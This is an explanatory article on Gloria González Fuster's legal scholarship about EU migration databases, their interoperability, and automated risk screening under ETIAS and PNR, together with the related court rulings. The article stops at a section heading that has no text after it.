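# Gloria González Fuster on EU migration databases, interoperability and automated border control

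## The scholar and the databases she writes about

Gloria González Fuster, born in Barcelona in 1975, is a legal scholar who specialises in data protection, the law on how organisations may collect and use information about people. She is an associate professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) and directs its research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS). Her 2013 doctoral thesis, which VUB lists as *The emergence of personal data protection as a fundamental right of the European Union*, became a book in 2014. According to LSTS's *Gloria González Fuster*, she has sat since 2017 on the expert group that advises the European Commission on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. She has written two studies for the European Parliament, one on artificial intelligence in policing and one on biometrics.

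A small part of this work is about borders, and there she writes about the EU's large-scale information systems. These central databases hold information on people or objects for border, visa, asylum or police authorities across the member states. Most of them exist to record third-country nationals (people who are not citizens of an EU member state).

### Her writings on borders

Six texts matter most, and she wrote only one of them alone.

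- *Huber, Marper and Others* (2010), a policy brief with Paul De Hert, Erika Ellyne and Serge Gutwirth, starts from two court rulings of December 2008. One concerned a German register of foreign residents, the other the British police's DNA database. The brief asks when a state may store such data and reuse them to fight crime.
- *Profiling in the European Union* (2010), a brief with Gutwirth and Ellyne, is about predictive data mining, in which software looks for patterns in masses of personal data and then sorts people into categories.
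- *When 'digital borders' meet 'surveilled geographical borders'* (2011), a book chapter with Gutwirth, uses "digital borders" for the databases on third-country nationals on the move. Its worry is that the EU will connect them to the surveillance of its physical frontier.
- *Privacy and Data Protection in the EU Security Continuum* (2011), a brief with De Hert and Gutwirth, asks which fundamental rights suffer most from the automated processing of data on individuals.
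- *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement* (2020), her own study for the Parliament's civil liberties committee, has a part on borders that deals with air passenger records and with ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa.
- *Person identification, human rights and ethical principles* (2021), written with Michalina Nadolna Peeters for the Parliament's science and technology panel, examines the Commission's proposal of April 2021 for a law on AI. As the abstract in LSTS's *New study on biometrics* makes clear, its main concerns are live facial recognition, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, so it bears on borders only indirectly.

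The three briefs came out of INEX, a three-year EU-funded project on the ethics of security inside and outside Europe's frontiers, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo coordinated. *Situating privacy and data protection* (2011), a 47-page paper from the same strand of the project, covers the legal problems at greater length. Gutwirth co-wrote all four of the listed texts from 2010 and 2011, and De Hert co-wrote two, so it is hard to tell which ideas began with González Fuster. The 2020 study is a better guide to her own views. Her short 2012 article, *Security and the Future of Personal Data Protection in the European Union*, which the journal *Security and Human Rights* put online again in 2023, treats immigration control as one of the many things the EU has come to class as "security", and the big databases as one of the means.

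There is little evidence that she wrote about these databases after 2021. The 2025 outputs on her university profile deal with the GDPR, inferences about gender, public participation in digital infrastructures and a court case on data transfers to the United States. Her fellowship at a United Nations research institute in Bruges, which began in December 2024, is on data governance and AI regulation, according to UNU-CRIS's *González Fuster, Gloria*. A 2018 paper with Marco Stefan has "cross-border" in its title but concerns police requests for electronic evidence held in another country.

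She appears to have written no separate work on Eurodac, the asylum database, and little on interoperability. Interoperability is the EU's term for linking its databases, under two 2019 regulations, so that authorities can search them together and compare the identity records in them. A footnote in the 2010 brief on *Huber* and *Marper* mentions an older version of the idea and cites a 2006 article by De Hert and Gutwirth. Her research group, LSTS, now hosts a five-year project on how interoperability works in practice, funded by the European Research Council. LSTS lists Rocco Bellanova as the project's leader and five researchers under him, but not González Fuster.

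### Six databases

The European Commission's *Interoperability* (2026), dated 30 June, lists four of the six systems as in use: the Schengen Information System (SIS), the Visa Information System (VIS), Eurodac and the Entry/Exit System (EES). It lists ETIAS and ECRIS-TCN, an index of criminal records, as still to come. An EU agency, eu-LISA, builds and runs all six. Their contents and users differ so much because the EU set them up one by one over three decades, for different purposes.

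| System | Whom it covers | What it holds | Who may search it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | EU citizens and third-country nationals: wanted and missing people, people under discreet watch, foreigners whom a state has banned from entry or ordered to leave. Also stolen or lost objects | An alert with the person's identity, the reason and the action to take; photographs and fingerprints where available | Police, border guards, customs, courts, visa and immigration authorities; some EU agencies | Running since 1995, in its third version |
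| VIS | Third-country nationals who apply for a visa | Application details, photograph, ten fingerprints, the decision | Visa, border, immigration and asylum authorities; police and Europol under conditions | Running since 2011 |
| Eurodac | Asylum applicants and several groups of irregular migrants | Fingerprints, facial image, identity details, copies of documents | Asylum and immigration authorities; police and Europol under conditions | Running since 2003; new version since June 2026 |
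| EES | Third-country nationals on short stays, with or without a visa | Travel document details, facial image, fingerprints, time and place of each entry and exit, refusals of entry | Border, visa and immigration authorities; police and Europol under conditions | Running; some states not yet applying it in full in September |
| ETIAS | Third-country nationals who need no visa | Answers from an online application | ETIAS offices, border guards; police and Europol under conditions | Not running; no launch date |
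| ECRIS-TCN | Third-country nationals with a conviction in a member state | Identity details, fingerprints, sometimes a facial image, and which state has the criminal record | Criminal records authorities; some EU agencies | Not yet running in June |

Legal scholars tend to describe all these databases as systems "for third-country nationals", as Karaiskou and Vavoula do in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm Assisted Decision Making*. That is right for Eurodac, the EES and ETIAS, and nearly right for the VIS, which also names hosts and sponsors who may well be EU citizens. The main exception is the SIS, which includes EU citizens wanted for arrest and mostly holds alerts about objects such as stolen cars and passports. Some SIS alerts, such as entry bans and return orders, do apply only to third-country nationals.

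ECRIS-TCN shows how a separate database for foreigners can come about for a practical reason. When a Belgian court convicts an Italian, Belgium notifies Italy, which keeps the full list of its citizens' convictions, so a prosecutor anywhere in the EU knows to ask Italy. A Moroccan citizen has no home state inside this network, so without a central index the prosecutor would have to ask every member state in turn. With the index, the prosecutor can look up which states have a record and request the details from them. But this also creates an EU-wide store of convicted foreigners' fingerprints, with no counterpart for convicted people who hold only EU nationality. The index also includes convicted EU citizens who hold a second, non-EU nationality, such as a Belgian who is also a Moroccan citizen.

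In the table, "under conditions" means that police and Europol, the EU's police agency, may consult the VIS, Eurodac and the EES to prevent, detect or investigate terrorism and other serious crime. The same will apply to ETIAS. Fighting crime is not the main purpose of any of these systems. Police access to the VIS dates from a 2008 EU decision, which González Fuster and colleagues cited two years later as an example of how more authorities tend to gain access to a database once it exists. Eurodac followed the same pattern a few years later, when lawmakers opened it to police searches from 2015.

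The EES, one of the two newest systems, began in October 2025 and was due to be in full use at every external border crossing by April 2026. The 150 days of leeway that followed ran out on 6 September, and nine member states then got permission to delay full enforcement, as Corry reported in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* (2026). ETIAS, the other new system, has been delayed again. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) described the August postponement as indefinite, and by mid-October a start in 2026 was unlikely, according to Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026).

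When the first briefs appeared in 2010, only the SIS and the old Eurodac were in operation; the VIS followed a year later. When González Fuster wrote the 2020 study, the laws on the EES, ETIAS and ECRIS-TCN were in force, but none of the three systems was operating yet. Nearly everything she has said about the newer systems is therefore based on legal texts and experience with older databases, not on evidence of how the newer ones perform.

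### The new Eurodac

Eurodac has changed more than any other system on the list since she wrote. It began in 2003 to help apply the EU's rules on which country must examine an asylum claim. Officials sent an applicant's fingerprints to the central database, and a match, called a hit, showed that the person had already registered elsewhere. The old database held fingerprints, the person's sex, a reference number and some administrative details, but no name, and it left out children under 14. This was enough for its narrow purpose, and in 2025 it identified more than 210,000 cases of asylum seekers whom another EU country had already registered, according to Euractiv's *Eurodac-Daten stellen die EU-Migrationsvorschriften auf die Probe*.

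The Eurodac Regulation of 2024, part of the EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum, widens the database in several directions at once.

- **Data.** Facial images now go in alongside fingerprints, together with names, dates of birth, nationalities and copies of identity or travel documents.
- **Children.** The minimum age falls from 14 to six. Lawmakers defended this partly as child protection, since a record can help to trace a missing child or reunite a family.
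- **People.** The database now keeps records on people whom a state finds living on its territory without permission. Under the old rules officials could check such a person's fingerprints against the database but could not store them. People rescued at sea and brought ashore have a category of their own, and so do refugees whom a state admits directly from abroad. Records on people with temporary protection are to follow later.
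- **Time.** Data on people who crossed the border irregularly stay for five years, up from 18 months. For asylum applicants the period remains ten years.

In *Managing migration through data*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Jacob (2025) concludes that Eurodac is becoming the "operational backbone" of EU migration management, well beyond its first purpose. That seems fair, since a database built to check whether an asylum seeker had applied before can now be used to identify a six-year-old whose family has never asked for asylum.

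The new version of Eurodac went live on 12 June 2026, and eu-LISA's *New Eurodac enters operation* presents the start as an important milestone. The database broke down that same day during a system update, and the Dutch immigration service said it had not been fully operational even before the failure (Reuters, *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day*, 2026). A few days later, eu-LISA's management board welcomed the entry into operation of the "first phase" of the system (eu-LISA, 2026), so the expansion was still incomplete.

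### The rights these systems touch

Three articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights come up often in this field. Article 7 protects private and family life. Article 8 protects personal data, which authorities must process fairly, for specified purposes and on a legal basis. It also gives everyone the right to see and correct the data held on them, and requires an independent authority to supervise compliance. Article 21 prohibits discrimination.

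Articles 7 and 8 overlap, and in some legal traditions the second grew out of the first. González Fuster's book is about how the second became a separate right. In the 2020 study, she points out that the separation matters in practice because data protection law serves all the fundamental rights. A breach may therefore matter because it leads to discrimination or an unfair trial, even where nobody's privacy in the everyday sense is at stake.

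Both articles protect "everyone", including a visa applicant in Dakar. Article 21 protects foreigners less than it appears to. Its first paragraph forbids discrimination against anyone on grounds such as race, ethnic origin and religion. Its second forbids discrimination on grounds of nationality, but it mirrors a rule in the EU treaties, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Vatsouras* (2009) that this rule does not cover differences in treatment between EU citizens and third-country nationals. The second paragraph is therefore little help to a traveller who complains that the EES takes fingerprints from Brazilians and not from Belgians. A complaint that a system works in practice against people of a certain ethnic origin is stronger, but much harder to prove.

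Article 52 of the Charter allows a law to limit the three rights if it respects their essence and if the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Most disputes over the databases are about necessity and proportionality.

Purpose limitation is the principle that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another. It follows from the "specified purposes" in Article 8. If a woman gives ten fingerprints to a consulate to get a tourist visa, and the police later run a print from a burglary against the VIS, that is secondary use, because the consulate collected the data for a different purpose. The principle allows secondary use only if lawmakers provide for it in a law and show that it is necessary and proportionate. Lawmakers have written police access into nearly every system, so it is fair to ask how much the principle still restrains anyone, as the 2010 briefs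 already did.

Several laws below the Charter govern data protection in the EU. The GDPR is the general one. The Law Enforcement Directive replaces it when authorities process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, and a third law covers the EU's own institutions and agencies, including eu-LISA. In the 2020 study, González Fuster calls the GDPR an unsuitable starting point for debates about policing, because another law with similar but weaker or different guarantees may apply, and because states may restrict even the GDPR's rights on crime-fighting grounds. Policy debates usually start from the GDPR and assume that its safeguards apply everywhere.

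## Storing and linking data about foreigners

González Fuster and colleagues opened their 2010 brief by describing how databases gain new uses. A state builds a database for one purpose, other authorities ask for access, someone connects it to a second database, and a few years later it is used for purposes nobody mentioned at the start. They call the result "multi-functional, hybrid information systems", and they looked for limits to this expansion in the two court rulings of December 2008.

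### Germany's register of foreigners

Heinz Huber, an Austrian, moved to Germany in 1996 to work as a self-employed insurance agent. Germany keeps a central register of foreigners who live there for more than three months. Huber's entry listed his name, date of birth, nationality, marital status, passports, past addresses, and each time he had entered or left the country. Germans were listed only in one of about 7,700 district registers, which held less information and also included Huber. In 2000 he asked the authorities to delete his data from the central register. They refused, and the dispute reached the European Court of Justice as *Heinz Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2008).

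Germany used the register for residence law, for statistics and for fighting crime, and the court looked at each use separately. It accepted the first in principle, because a state may check whether a citizen of another EU country has the right to live there and may keep the data it needs for that. But the register must hold nothing more, only authorities that deal with residence may consult it, and a central register must make it easier to apply residence law effectively than separate registers would. For statistics, anonymous figures are enough, so Germany had no need to store names.

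Germany lost outright on the use of the register to fight crime. The judges reasoned that the police prosecute offences whoever commits them, so a resident Austrian is in the same position as a German where crime is concerned. A register that covers the Austrian but not the German therefore discriminates by nationality. The court relied on the treaties' ban on nationality discrimination because the EU's data protection directive of the time did not apply to policing, so the court could not use it to assess whether the police use was necessary.

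Miguel Poiares Maduro, the court's advocate general (an adviser who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide), had written that watching foreigners more closely than citizens casts an "unpleasant shadow" over them. González Fuster and her co-authors called the wider effect "shadows of suspicion". If the police can search a list of resident foreigners but have no equivalent list of citizens, the search can only turn up a foreigner. González Fuster and her co-authors argue that lawmakers must consider who is in the database and who is not, as well as the seriousness of the crimes, which politicians usually cite to defend police access.

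### Data kept for crimes that have not happened

The other ruling, *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom*, came from the European Court of Human Rights, a Council of Europe court that is separate from the EU. British police had taken fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles from two suspects. A court acquitted one, and the case against the other ended without a verdict. The police kept the data anyway, with no time limit. According to the brief, no other Council of Europe state expressly allowed systematic and indefinite storage of DNA from people in either situation.

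The Strasbourg judges found a breach of the right to private life. They objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" power to keep the data. They also held that storing the data carries a risk of stigma even if nobody looks at the record, because it puts innocent people in a collection meant mainly for convicts. They thought this especially harmful for minors. They did not rule out keeping unconvicted people's data for a limited time.

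The brief's most original contribution is its distinction between two reasons for storing data. Under a "post-crime" logic, the police keep data to solve an offence already committed, while under a "purely preventive" logic they keep it because it might help with future offences.

Data protection law measures storage against the purpose of collection, so whoever describes the purpose more or less decides how long data can be kept. Suppose a man gives a DNA sample after his arrest for burglary, and a court then acquits him. The purpose of the same sample can be described in two ways. If the police took it to solve the burglary, that purpose no longer applies and they should destroy the sample. If they took it to stock a database for future use, no storage period is too long, because the purpose never expires.

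The Strasbourg court's judgment acknowledges that the police take a sample to link a person to a particular crime and keep it to identify future offenders. The authors fault the judges for accepting that storage serves the detection of crime and "therefore" its prevention, without asking when data taken for one purpose may serve the other. The judges thus left open why a democratic state may store innocent people's data for crimes that may never happen.

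That seems a fair criticism of the reasoning, though slightly harsh on the court. The applicants won even on the assumption that prevention was a legitimate aim, so the judges did not need to go further. The authors do not give their own answer either. They say there is no objective reason to think such people are more likely than others to offend, but they offer no figures, and a government with data on re-arrests might dispute the claim. They also do not say whether a purely preventive database could ever be lawful, or how long it could keep a record.

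The argument fits border databases better than the DNA database it was written about, although the brief does not apply it to them. A visa applicant or asylum seeker has usually not been a suspect in anything, so no past crime justified keeping their data. Lawmakers give the police access to these systems because some of the people in them may later appear in an investigation.

### Who can rely on *Huber*

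The treaties forbid "any discrimination on grounds of nationality", but this ban does not let a Moroccan living in Cologne rely on *Huber*. The European Court of Justice made this clear six months after its *Huber* judgment, in a case that did not involve databases. *Athanasios Vatsouras, Josif Koupatantze v Arbeitsgemeinschaft (ARGE) Nürnberg 900* (2009) concerned two Greeks in Germany who had lost their jobs and then their benefits. The German judge asked, among other things, whether a state may refuse EU citizens benefits that it gives to illegal immigrants. The court replied that the ban only protects citizens of one member state who are treated worse than citizens of another.

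The Greeks could not use the ban because they were comparing themselves with people from outside the EU, so someone from outside the EU who compares himself with EU citizens cannot use it either. The ban therefore does not protect a Moroccan from the police search that *Huber* forbids for an Austrian. In *Mehr Datenschutz für 2,2 Millionen Unionsbürger?* (2009), Humanistische Union put the number of EU citizens who might benefit from *Huber* at 2.2 million, a figure that excludes Germany's other foreign residents.

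This conclusion comes from reading the two judgments together, and González Fuster and her co-authors do not draw it. They do not overstate the ruling in *Huber*, since both their heading and their account of the case limit it to discrimination "among EU-Citizens". But in closing they write of shadows over "different categories of persons" and never mention that the people in Eurodac and the VIS cannot rely on the part of *Huber* about crime, which is a considerable gap in a brief about large EU databases.

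Some lawyers question the narrow reading. Chloé Hublet, who calls it the "classic" interpretation, sets out arguments on both sides. One argument against it is that EU law now covers visas, asylum and immigration, which mostly concern third-country nationals, so the treaties' reach no longer depends on who has free movement rights. Article 20 of the Charter, which makes everyone equal before the law, might offer another legal basis for a challenge, although a government would answer that foreigners and citizens are not in comparable positions at a border.

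Other parts of these two cases help third-country nationals more. According to a footnote in the brief, Maduro also argued that opening the register to authorities other than the immigration ones breached the right to private life and was therefore unnecessary in law. That argument applies to people of any nationality, but the court did not adopt it. *Marper* protects anyone whose data a state holds, citizen or not, so it is probably the more useful of the two rulings for people in the EU's migration databases.

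This adds some weight to a point González Fuster made in a 2012 article on security and data protection. The European Commission had just proposed the laws that became the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, and had removed almost every mention of privacy from them in favour of the newer right to data protection. She doubted that this was wise, because the European Court of Human Rights' case law on privacy sets strict conditions for any interference, whereas the Court of Justice was still inconsistent about what the newer right contained and when a state could limit it. She was writing about the whole field, but people who cannot use the nationality argument depend on those privacy tests more than most.

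### Two kinds of border

In their 2011 chapter, Gonzalez-Fuster and Gutwirth distinguished between databases about people who cross a border, or want or need to, and surveillance of whatever happens at the physical frontier. Citing recent signs in policy and technology, they feared that the two were becoming connected, and thought this was happening "dangerously" at the edge of the legal framework that protects fundamental rights. They also thought the databases were already merging with other kinds of security data processing. In their abstract, they wrote that the development mainly damages the right to data protection and ultimately challenges the right to private life as well.

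In a brief from the same year, González Fuster and colleagues pursue this line of thought in relation to the "EU security continuum", the overlap between internal security, such as policing, and external security, such as border control. They ask how to protect democratic societies as well as the individuals whose data the authorities process.

Eurodac's new category for people a state rescues at sea is perhaps a small step towards the connection that the 2011 chapter warned of. But the large project of the following decade was to connect the databases to each other.

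### How the 2019 regulations link the databases

The Commission first suggested linking the databases in 2005, but the idea met resistance and did not become law. *Formatting European security integration through database interoperability* (2022) traces how it came back after the Paris attacks of 2015 and became law in 2019. *Regulation (EU) 2019/817* (2019) covers borders and visas, and a twin regulation covers police cooperation, asylum and migration. Together they set up four components.

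1. The European search portal lets an officer enter a name or a fingerprint once and search all six databases, plus Europol's and Interpol's. The officer sees results only from systems that he or she already has the right to use.
2. The shared biometric matching service compares fingerprints and faces across the databases. It works with templates, which are numerical descriptions of the features in an image. ETIAS takes no part, since it holds no biometrics.
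3. The common identity repository holds one file for each person in the EES, the VIS, ETIAS, Eurodac or ECRIS-TCN, with names, dates of birth, travel documents, fingerprints and facial images where the original system has them. The rest of the record, such as the decision on a visa, stays where it was. The SIS remains outside the repository.
4. The multiple-identity detector looks for one person who appears under several identities, or several people who appear under one. It stores its findings as coloured links between records.

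For example, once everything is running, a Tunisian woman might visit France on a visa. At the airport, the EES creates a file with her face, passport number and surname. A year later she marries, takes her husband's surname, gets a new passport and applies for another visa. When the consulate enters the application in the VIS, the detector starts a comparison with the other databases. The matching service finds the same face in the EES with a different surname and passport.

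The detector then creates a yellow link, which a person has to check. The visa authority does this because a visa record triggered the comparison. An official looks at both identities and the marriage certificate, then turns the link white to show that they belong to one person who has a good reason for having two names. The repository adds the new details to her existing file, and the official has to tell her about the link.

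If the official had concluded that she was using a second identity without justification, the link would be red, and other authorities would see it when they next searched for her. The regulation does not let them act against her solely because of a red link. A green link is for two different people whose data look alike, such as two men with the same name and birthday.

The white link is the right result here, but it depends on an official having the documents and the time to read them. Since mostly women change their surname on marriage, this check will fall mostly on women.

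### When the police may search the repository

Police officers can access the repository in two situations, one of which is an identity check. They may take a person's biometrics on the spot and use them to search the repository if the person has no credible document or will not cooperate, or if they doubt the person's papers or stated identity. The person must be present, and officers may not search for a child under 12 unless it is in the child's interest. The member state must also have passed a law that allows these searches and names the police forces that may make them. The EU regulation does not require officers to suspect a crime.

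The other situation is an investigation into terrorism or another serious crime. Here the police or Europol need reasonable grounds to believe that a search will help in the specific case. The repository first returns only the name of the database that holds a record on the person. To read the record, investigators must request access under that database's own rules. Tagliapietra calls this two-step procedure a "hit/no hit" process in a brief for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank (Tagliapietra (2022), in *More connected*).

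Critics he cites object that the hit itself reveals information about the person. If the answer is "Eurodac", the officer learns that the person has probably asked for asylum or entered irregularly. The regulation lets the police use that answer only to request the full record, but the officer will still remember it, and it would be hard to prove that it had influenced a later decision.

### The case for linking and the case against

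The Commission argued that scattered data let people avoid detection. Dimitris Avramopoulos, then the commissioner for migration, promised to "close gaps and remove blind spots". The best argument for linking the databases is that it would help detect identity fraud. If a man with an entry ban in the SIS applies for a visa under a false name, a name search will miss him, but comparing fingerprints across the SIS and the visa database should identify him. Tagliapietra also lists faster decisions at the border, fewer duplicate records and common standards for data quality among the likely benefits.

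Reinhard Kreissl doubted the security case on practical grounds in *Will More Data Bring More Security?*, a chapter in CEPS's 2017 collection on EU security policy. Many of the attackers in recent terrorist cases had grown up in Europe and held European passports, so a database of foreigners would not have covered them. Authorities already had information on the attackers and had not acted on it. Kreissl also noted that the more people a state registers, the more likely it is to find a file on the attacker afterwards, which can make a database look more useful than it was. His argument does not affect the case for using the data to catch identity fraud, but it weakens the link to terrorism that revived the project.

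Legal critics start from purpose limitation. The Commission treated the separation of the databases as a fault, but *Formatting European security integration* points out that it was partly deliberate, because separate systems stop officials from using data for any purpose that arises. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, accepts that systems may exchange data, but holds that linking them must not make data accessible through another system or give anyone more than they need. The identity checks are hard to reconcile with these limits. Consulates and asylum offices collected the data to decide on visas and asylum claims, and a patrol can now use it to identify someone in the street.

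The Supervisor had also warned that once an exchange becomes technically possible, the pressure to use it grows. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency pointed out the risks for individuals while the Commission's expert group was still working. In 2021, the scholar Blasi Casagran wrote that the regulations may infringe the right to data protection. In *Border security and the digitalisation of sovereignty*, Martins, Lidén and Jumbert (2022) argue that the linked databases move the border inland by turning ordinary police work into a form of border control. In *Europe's new digital borders*, Leese raises concerns about suspicion, mass surveillance and internal policing that are close to those in the 2010 brief.

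It comes closer still in light of *Huber*. The repository covers only third-country nationals, apart from some EU citizens who also hold a non-EU nationality, and the police may search it. Under *Huber*, a member state could not build the same kind of database on resident citizens of other EU countries and use it to fight crime.

Hardly any of this critique is González Fuster's own. Her closest contribution is *A Security Union in Full Respect of Fundamental Rights*, a short chapter in the same CEPS collection, which appeared a month before the Commission proposed the regulations. The chapter discusses three Court of Justice cases but does not analyse interoperability. The Court had struck down the EU's law on storing everyone's communications records and a Commission decision on data transfers to the United States, and had blocked an agreement to send air passengers' data to Canada.

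The Commission had nonetheless just reviewed its security policy and found fundamental rights well protected, partly because the court was doing its job. González Fuster thought the defeats suggested the opposite. She wanted lawmakers to show, before passing a measure, that each use of personal data is strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. She also wanted them to count how many years an unlawful measure stays in force, and how much data the authorities wrongly keep, before a court stops it. Under her test, lawmakers would have to ask whether the EU could catch false identities without also letting the police search everyone in the repository. She appears not to have published an answer to that question.

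## Profiling travellers and screening asylum seekers

Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. It can pick out travellers who have no record and whom a database search would therefore miss. González Fuster and colleagues dealt with one form of it, predictive data mining, in their second brief of 2010, subtitled "A high-risk practice". Data mining uses patterns, so it can flag a traveller who is not on any watchlist but resembles people who caused trouble before.

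They wrote that the technique already existed in the EU, and complained that there was no satisfactory debate about its possible effects on fundamental rights. Ten years later, in her study for the European Parliament, González Fuster found that EU laws on border databases increasingly provided for algorithmic decision-making, usually under names other than artificial intelligence. Her main example is the ETIAS travel authorisation.

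### One application

Suppose Camila, a 26-year-old cleaner from Cali in Colombia, wants to spend two weeks in Madrid. Colombians need no visa for a short visit, so once ETIAS is running she will have to fill in an online form and pay a fee. The fee has risen from €7 to €20, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*. She will have to give details including her date and place of birth, sex, nationality, parents' first names, home address, education and occupation.

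The central system compares her answers with earlier ETIAS applications, the SIS, the EES, the VIS, Eurodac, and data from Europol and Interpol. It also checks a new watchlist, to which Europol and the member states can add people they suspect of terrorism or another serious crime, and people they have reasonable grounds to believe will commit one. Listing the second group is an example of the "purely preventive" storage that the brief on *Huber* and *Marper* criticised.

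Camila is in none of these databases. The system then compares her data with the risk indicators, which are combinations of traits that it treats as signs of risk. An invented indicator, for an invented traveller like Camila, might describe Colombian women aged 20 to 30 who live in Cali, have no higher education and work as cleaners. Camila fits this description, so the system records a hit. Without a hit, she would have received her authorisation automatically, probably within minutes.

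The ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of the EU's border agency Frontex, then checks whether her data match the indicator. If they do, the file goes to Spain's national unit, which decides whether to let her travel. The Spanish officials must assess her individual risk, and the regulation forbids them to refuse her automatically because of an indicator. They can ask for more information or an interview, which can extend the wait to 14 or 30 days. Even if she gets an authorisation, a border guard in Madrid can turn her away.

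The indicator therefore affects Camila even if officials eventually approve her. She has to wait and perhaps explain herself, while a Colombian dentist who fits no indicator travels without any official looking at the form.

### Who writes the indicators

The regulation lists security, illegal immigration and high epidemic risks, and leaves the European Commission to define them in more detail using several kinds of evidence.

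- EES statistics on groups of travellers who overstay, or whom border guards refuse entry, at abnormal rates.
- ETIAS's own statistics on groups with abnormal rates of refusal.
- Correlations between what people write on the form and what happens later, such as overstaying.
- Evidence from member states about security risks and overstaying, and information about epidemics from member states, the EU's disease control agency and the World Health Organization.

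The Central Unit at Frontex then turns the risks into indicators that combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and job group. It must first consult a Screening Board of officials from the national units, Frontex and Europol. The regulation classes the comparison as profiling in the GDPR's sense and calls the algorithm behind it the "screening rules".

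Timo Zandstra and Evelien Brouwer report in Verfassungsblog's *Fundamental Rights at the Digital Border* (2022) that when researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles asked Frontex about the algorithm, the agency replied that "filtering queries" would be a better term and that no form of AI was involved. That may well be accurate, since a fixed list of traits is a simple filter. But the concern in the 2010 brief was with sorting people by patterns found in other people's data, which a simple filter can also do.

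EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes similar indicators for visa applicants, which also cover the purpose of the trip and the country of first entry. González Fuster mentions the Commission's 2018 proposal for these indicators only in a footnote.

### Her argument about discrimination

The ETIAS Regulation forbids indicators based on information that reveals a person's colour, race, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, political opinions, disability or sexual orientation, among other traits. Indicators may not rely on sex or age alone, but may combine them with other traits. González Fuster observes that the doors to undue discrimination are "not fully closed", because indicators may still use education or job group. She also notes that data protection law does not count gender among the "special categories" of data that get extra protection, although there is broad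 agreement that algorithms can discriminate by gender.

The regulation bans indicators that reveal social origin, yet education and job group, such as having left school early and working as a cleaner, are a fairly good guide to it.

Place of residence can stand in for ethnicity in the same way. The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board advises on the indicators, and Statewatch's *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* describes the board's note on discrimination. The board's example is Detroit, where about 80% of the population is African American. An indicator that includes Detroit would mostly flag Black travellers, even though the form never asks about race. According to Statewatch, the board lists nationality, country of residence and city of residence among its examples of prohibited indicators, but the regulation expressly allows indicators to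 include all three. The board can hardly overrule the regulation, so its note probably works best as a warning against indicators that rely mainly on one of these traits.

There is also a risk that the system's results will be used as evidence for its own indicators. Suppose 10,000 people apply from each of two cities and are equally likely to break the rules. An indicator flags 1,000 applicants from the first city and 100 from the second. Officials review the flagged applications and refuse one in five, which is 200 from the first city and 20 from the second. The first city now has ten times the refusal rate of the second, and "abnormal rates of refusals" are among the statistics that justify new indicators.

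In the study, González Fuster describes this kind of loop in American police data, which partly record where the police chose to look, but she does not apply the argument to ETIAS. It applies well to refusals, which are decisions by officials, and less well to overstaying, which depends on what travellers do. Even so, people who are refused never travel, so no one finds out whether they would have gone home on time. Overstay figures can also be wrong. González Fuster cites a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency in which most of the travellers questioned worried about the reliability of the planned border systems. The agency warned that bad data could mark people as overstayers by mistake. If the EES misses an exit, the recorded overstay rate for the traveller's whole group rises slightly.

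### The rulings on air passengers

European courts have not yet ruled on ETIAS, but the Court of Justice has twice dealt with the automated screening of passenger name records (PNR), the booking data that airlines hold. It first did so in 2017, when it blocked the PNR agreement with Canada in *Opinion 1/15*. Canada would have used pre-established models and criteria to analyse every passenger's data before they landed, even with no reason to suspect them individually. The court did not object to automated screening as such, but it required the models to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and to single out people who might be under "reasonable suspicion" of terrorism or serious transnational crime. A person also had to re-examine each hit before the authorities acted against the passenger.

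González Fuster sets out these conditions just before she discusses ETIAS, but she does not apply them to it one by one. ETIAS meets the condition about human re-examination, at least on paper, but it is doubtful that it meets the one about suspicion. Fitting a group with a high overstay rate falls well short of reasonable suspicion of anything, and overstaying is not terrorism or serious transnational crime.

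The EU has its own PNR scheme, under a 2016 directive that requires airlines to send booking data to national police units. Bellanova and González Fuster (2019) explain in *Composting and computing* that these units look for "unknown suspects" by drawing up profiles and matching passengers to them. The units can also use old records to improve the profiles, which is one reason to keep the data for five years. Bellanova and González Fuster compare this to composting, because the records partly decay (the units mask the names after a while) and then feed into improved profiles.

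The directive was already before the court when González Fuster wrote her 2020 study, because a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged Belgium's version of it. In June 2022, in the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the judges upheld the directive but read it narrowly. They ruled that:

- the units may not use AI that can change the assessment process or its criteria without human intervention, because it may then be impossible to know why the system flagged someone, which makes the result hard to challenge;
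- the criteria must not discriminate, directly or indirectly, and must take account of evidence in a passenger's favour as well as evidence against;
- after six months, the units may keep a passenger's data only if there is objective evidence of a risk, which removes most of the compost.

In 2018 and 2019, human review showed that at least five of every six people identified by the automated screening were false matches. The CJEU accepted that this error rate made the system less suitable for its purpose, but not unsuitable, provided that people checked the results properly.

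A system that looks for something rare can be expected to produce a high share of false matches. Suppose that a million people apply for an ETIAS authorisation and 1,000 of them pose a risk. An indicator that catches 800 of the 1,000 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would produce 9,990 false hits, so about 93 of every 100 people flagged would be harmless. These figures are invented, but they show why so much depends on the officials in the national units.

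### Does the 2022 ruling bind ETIAS?

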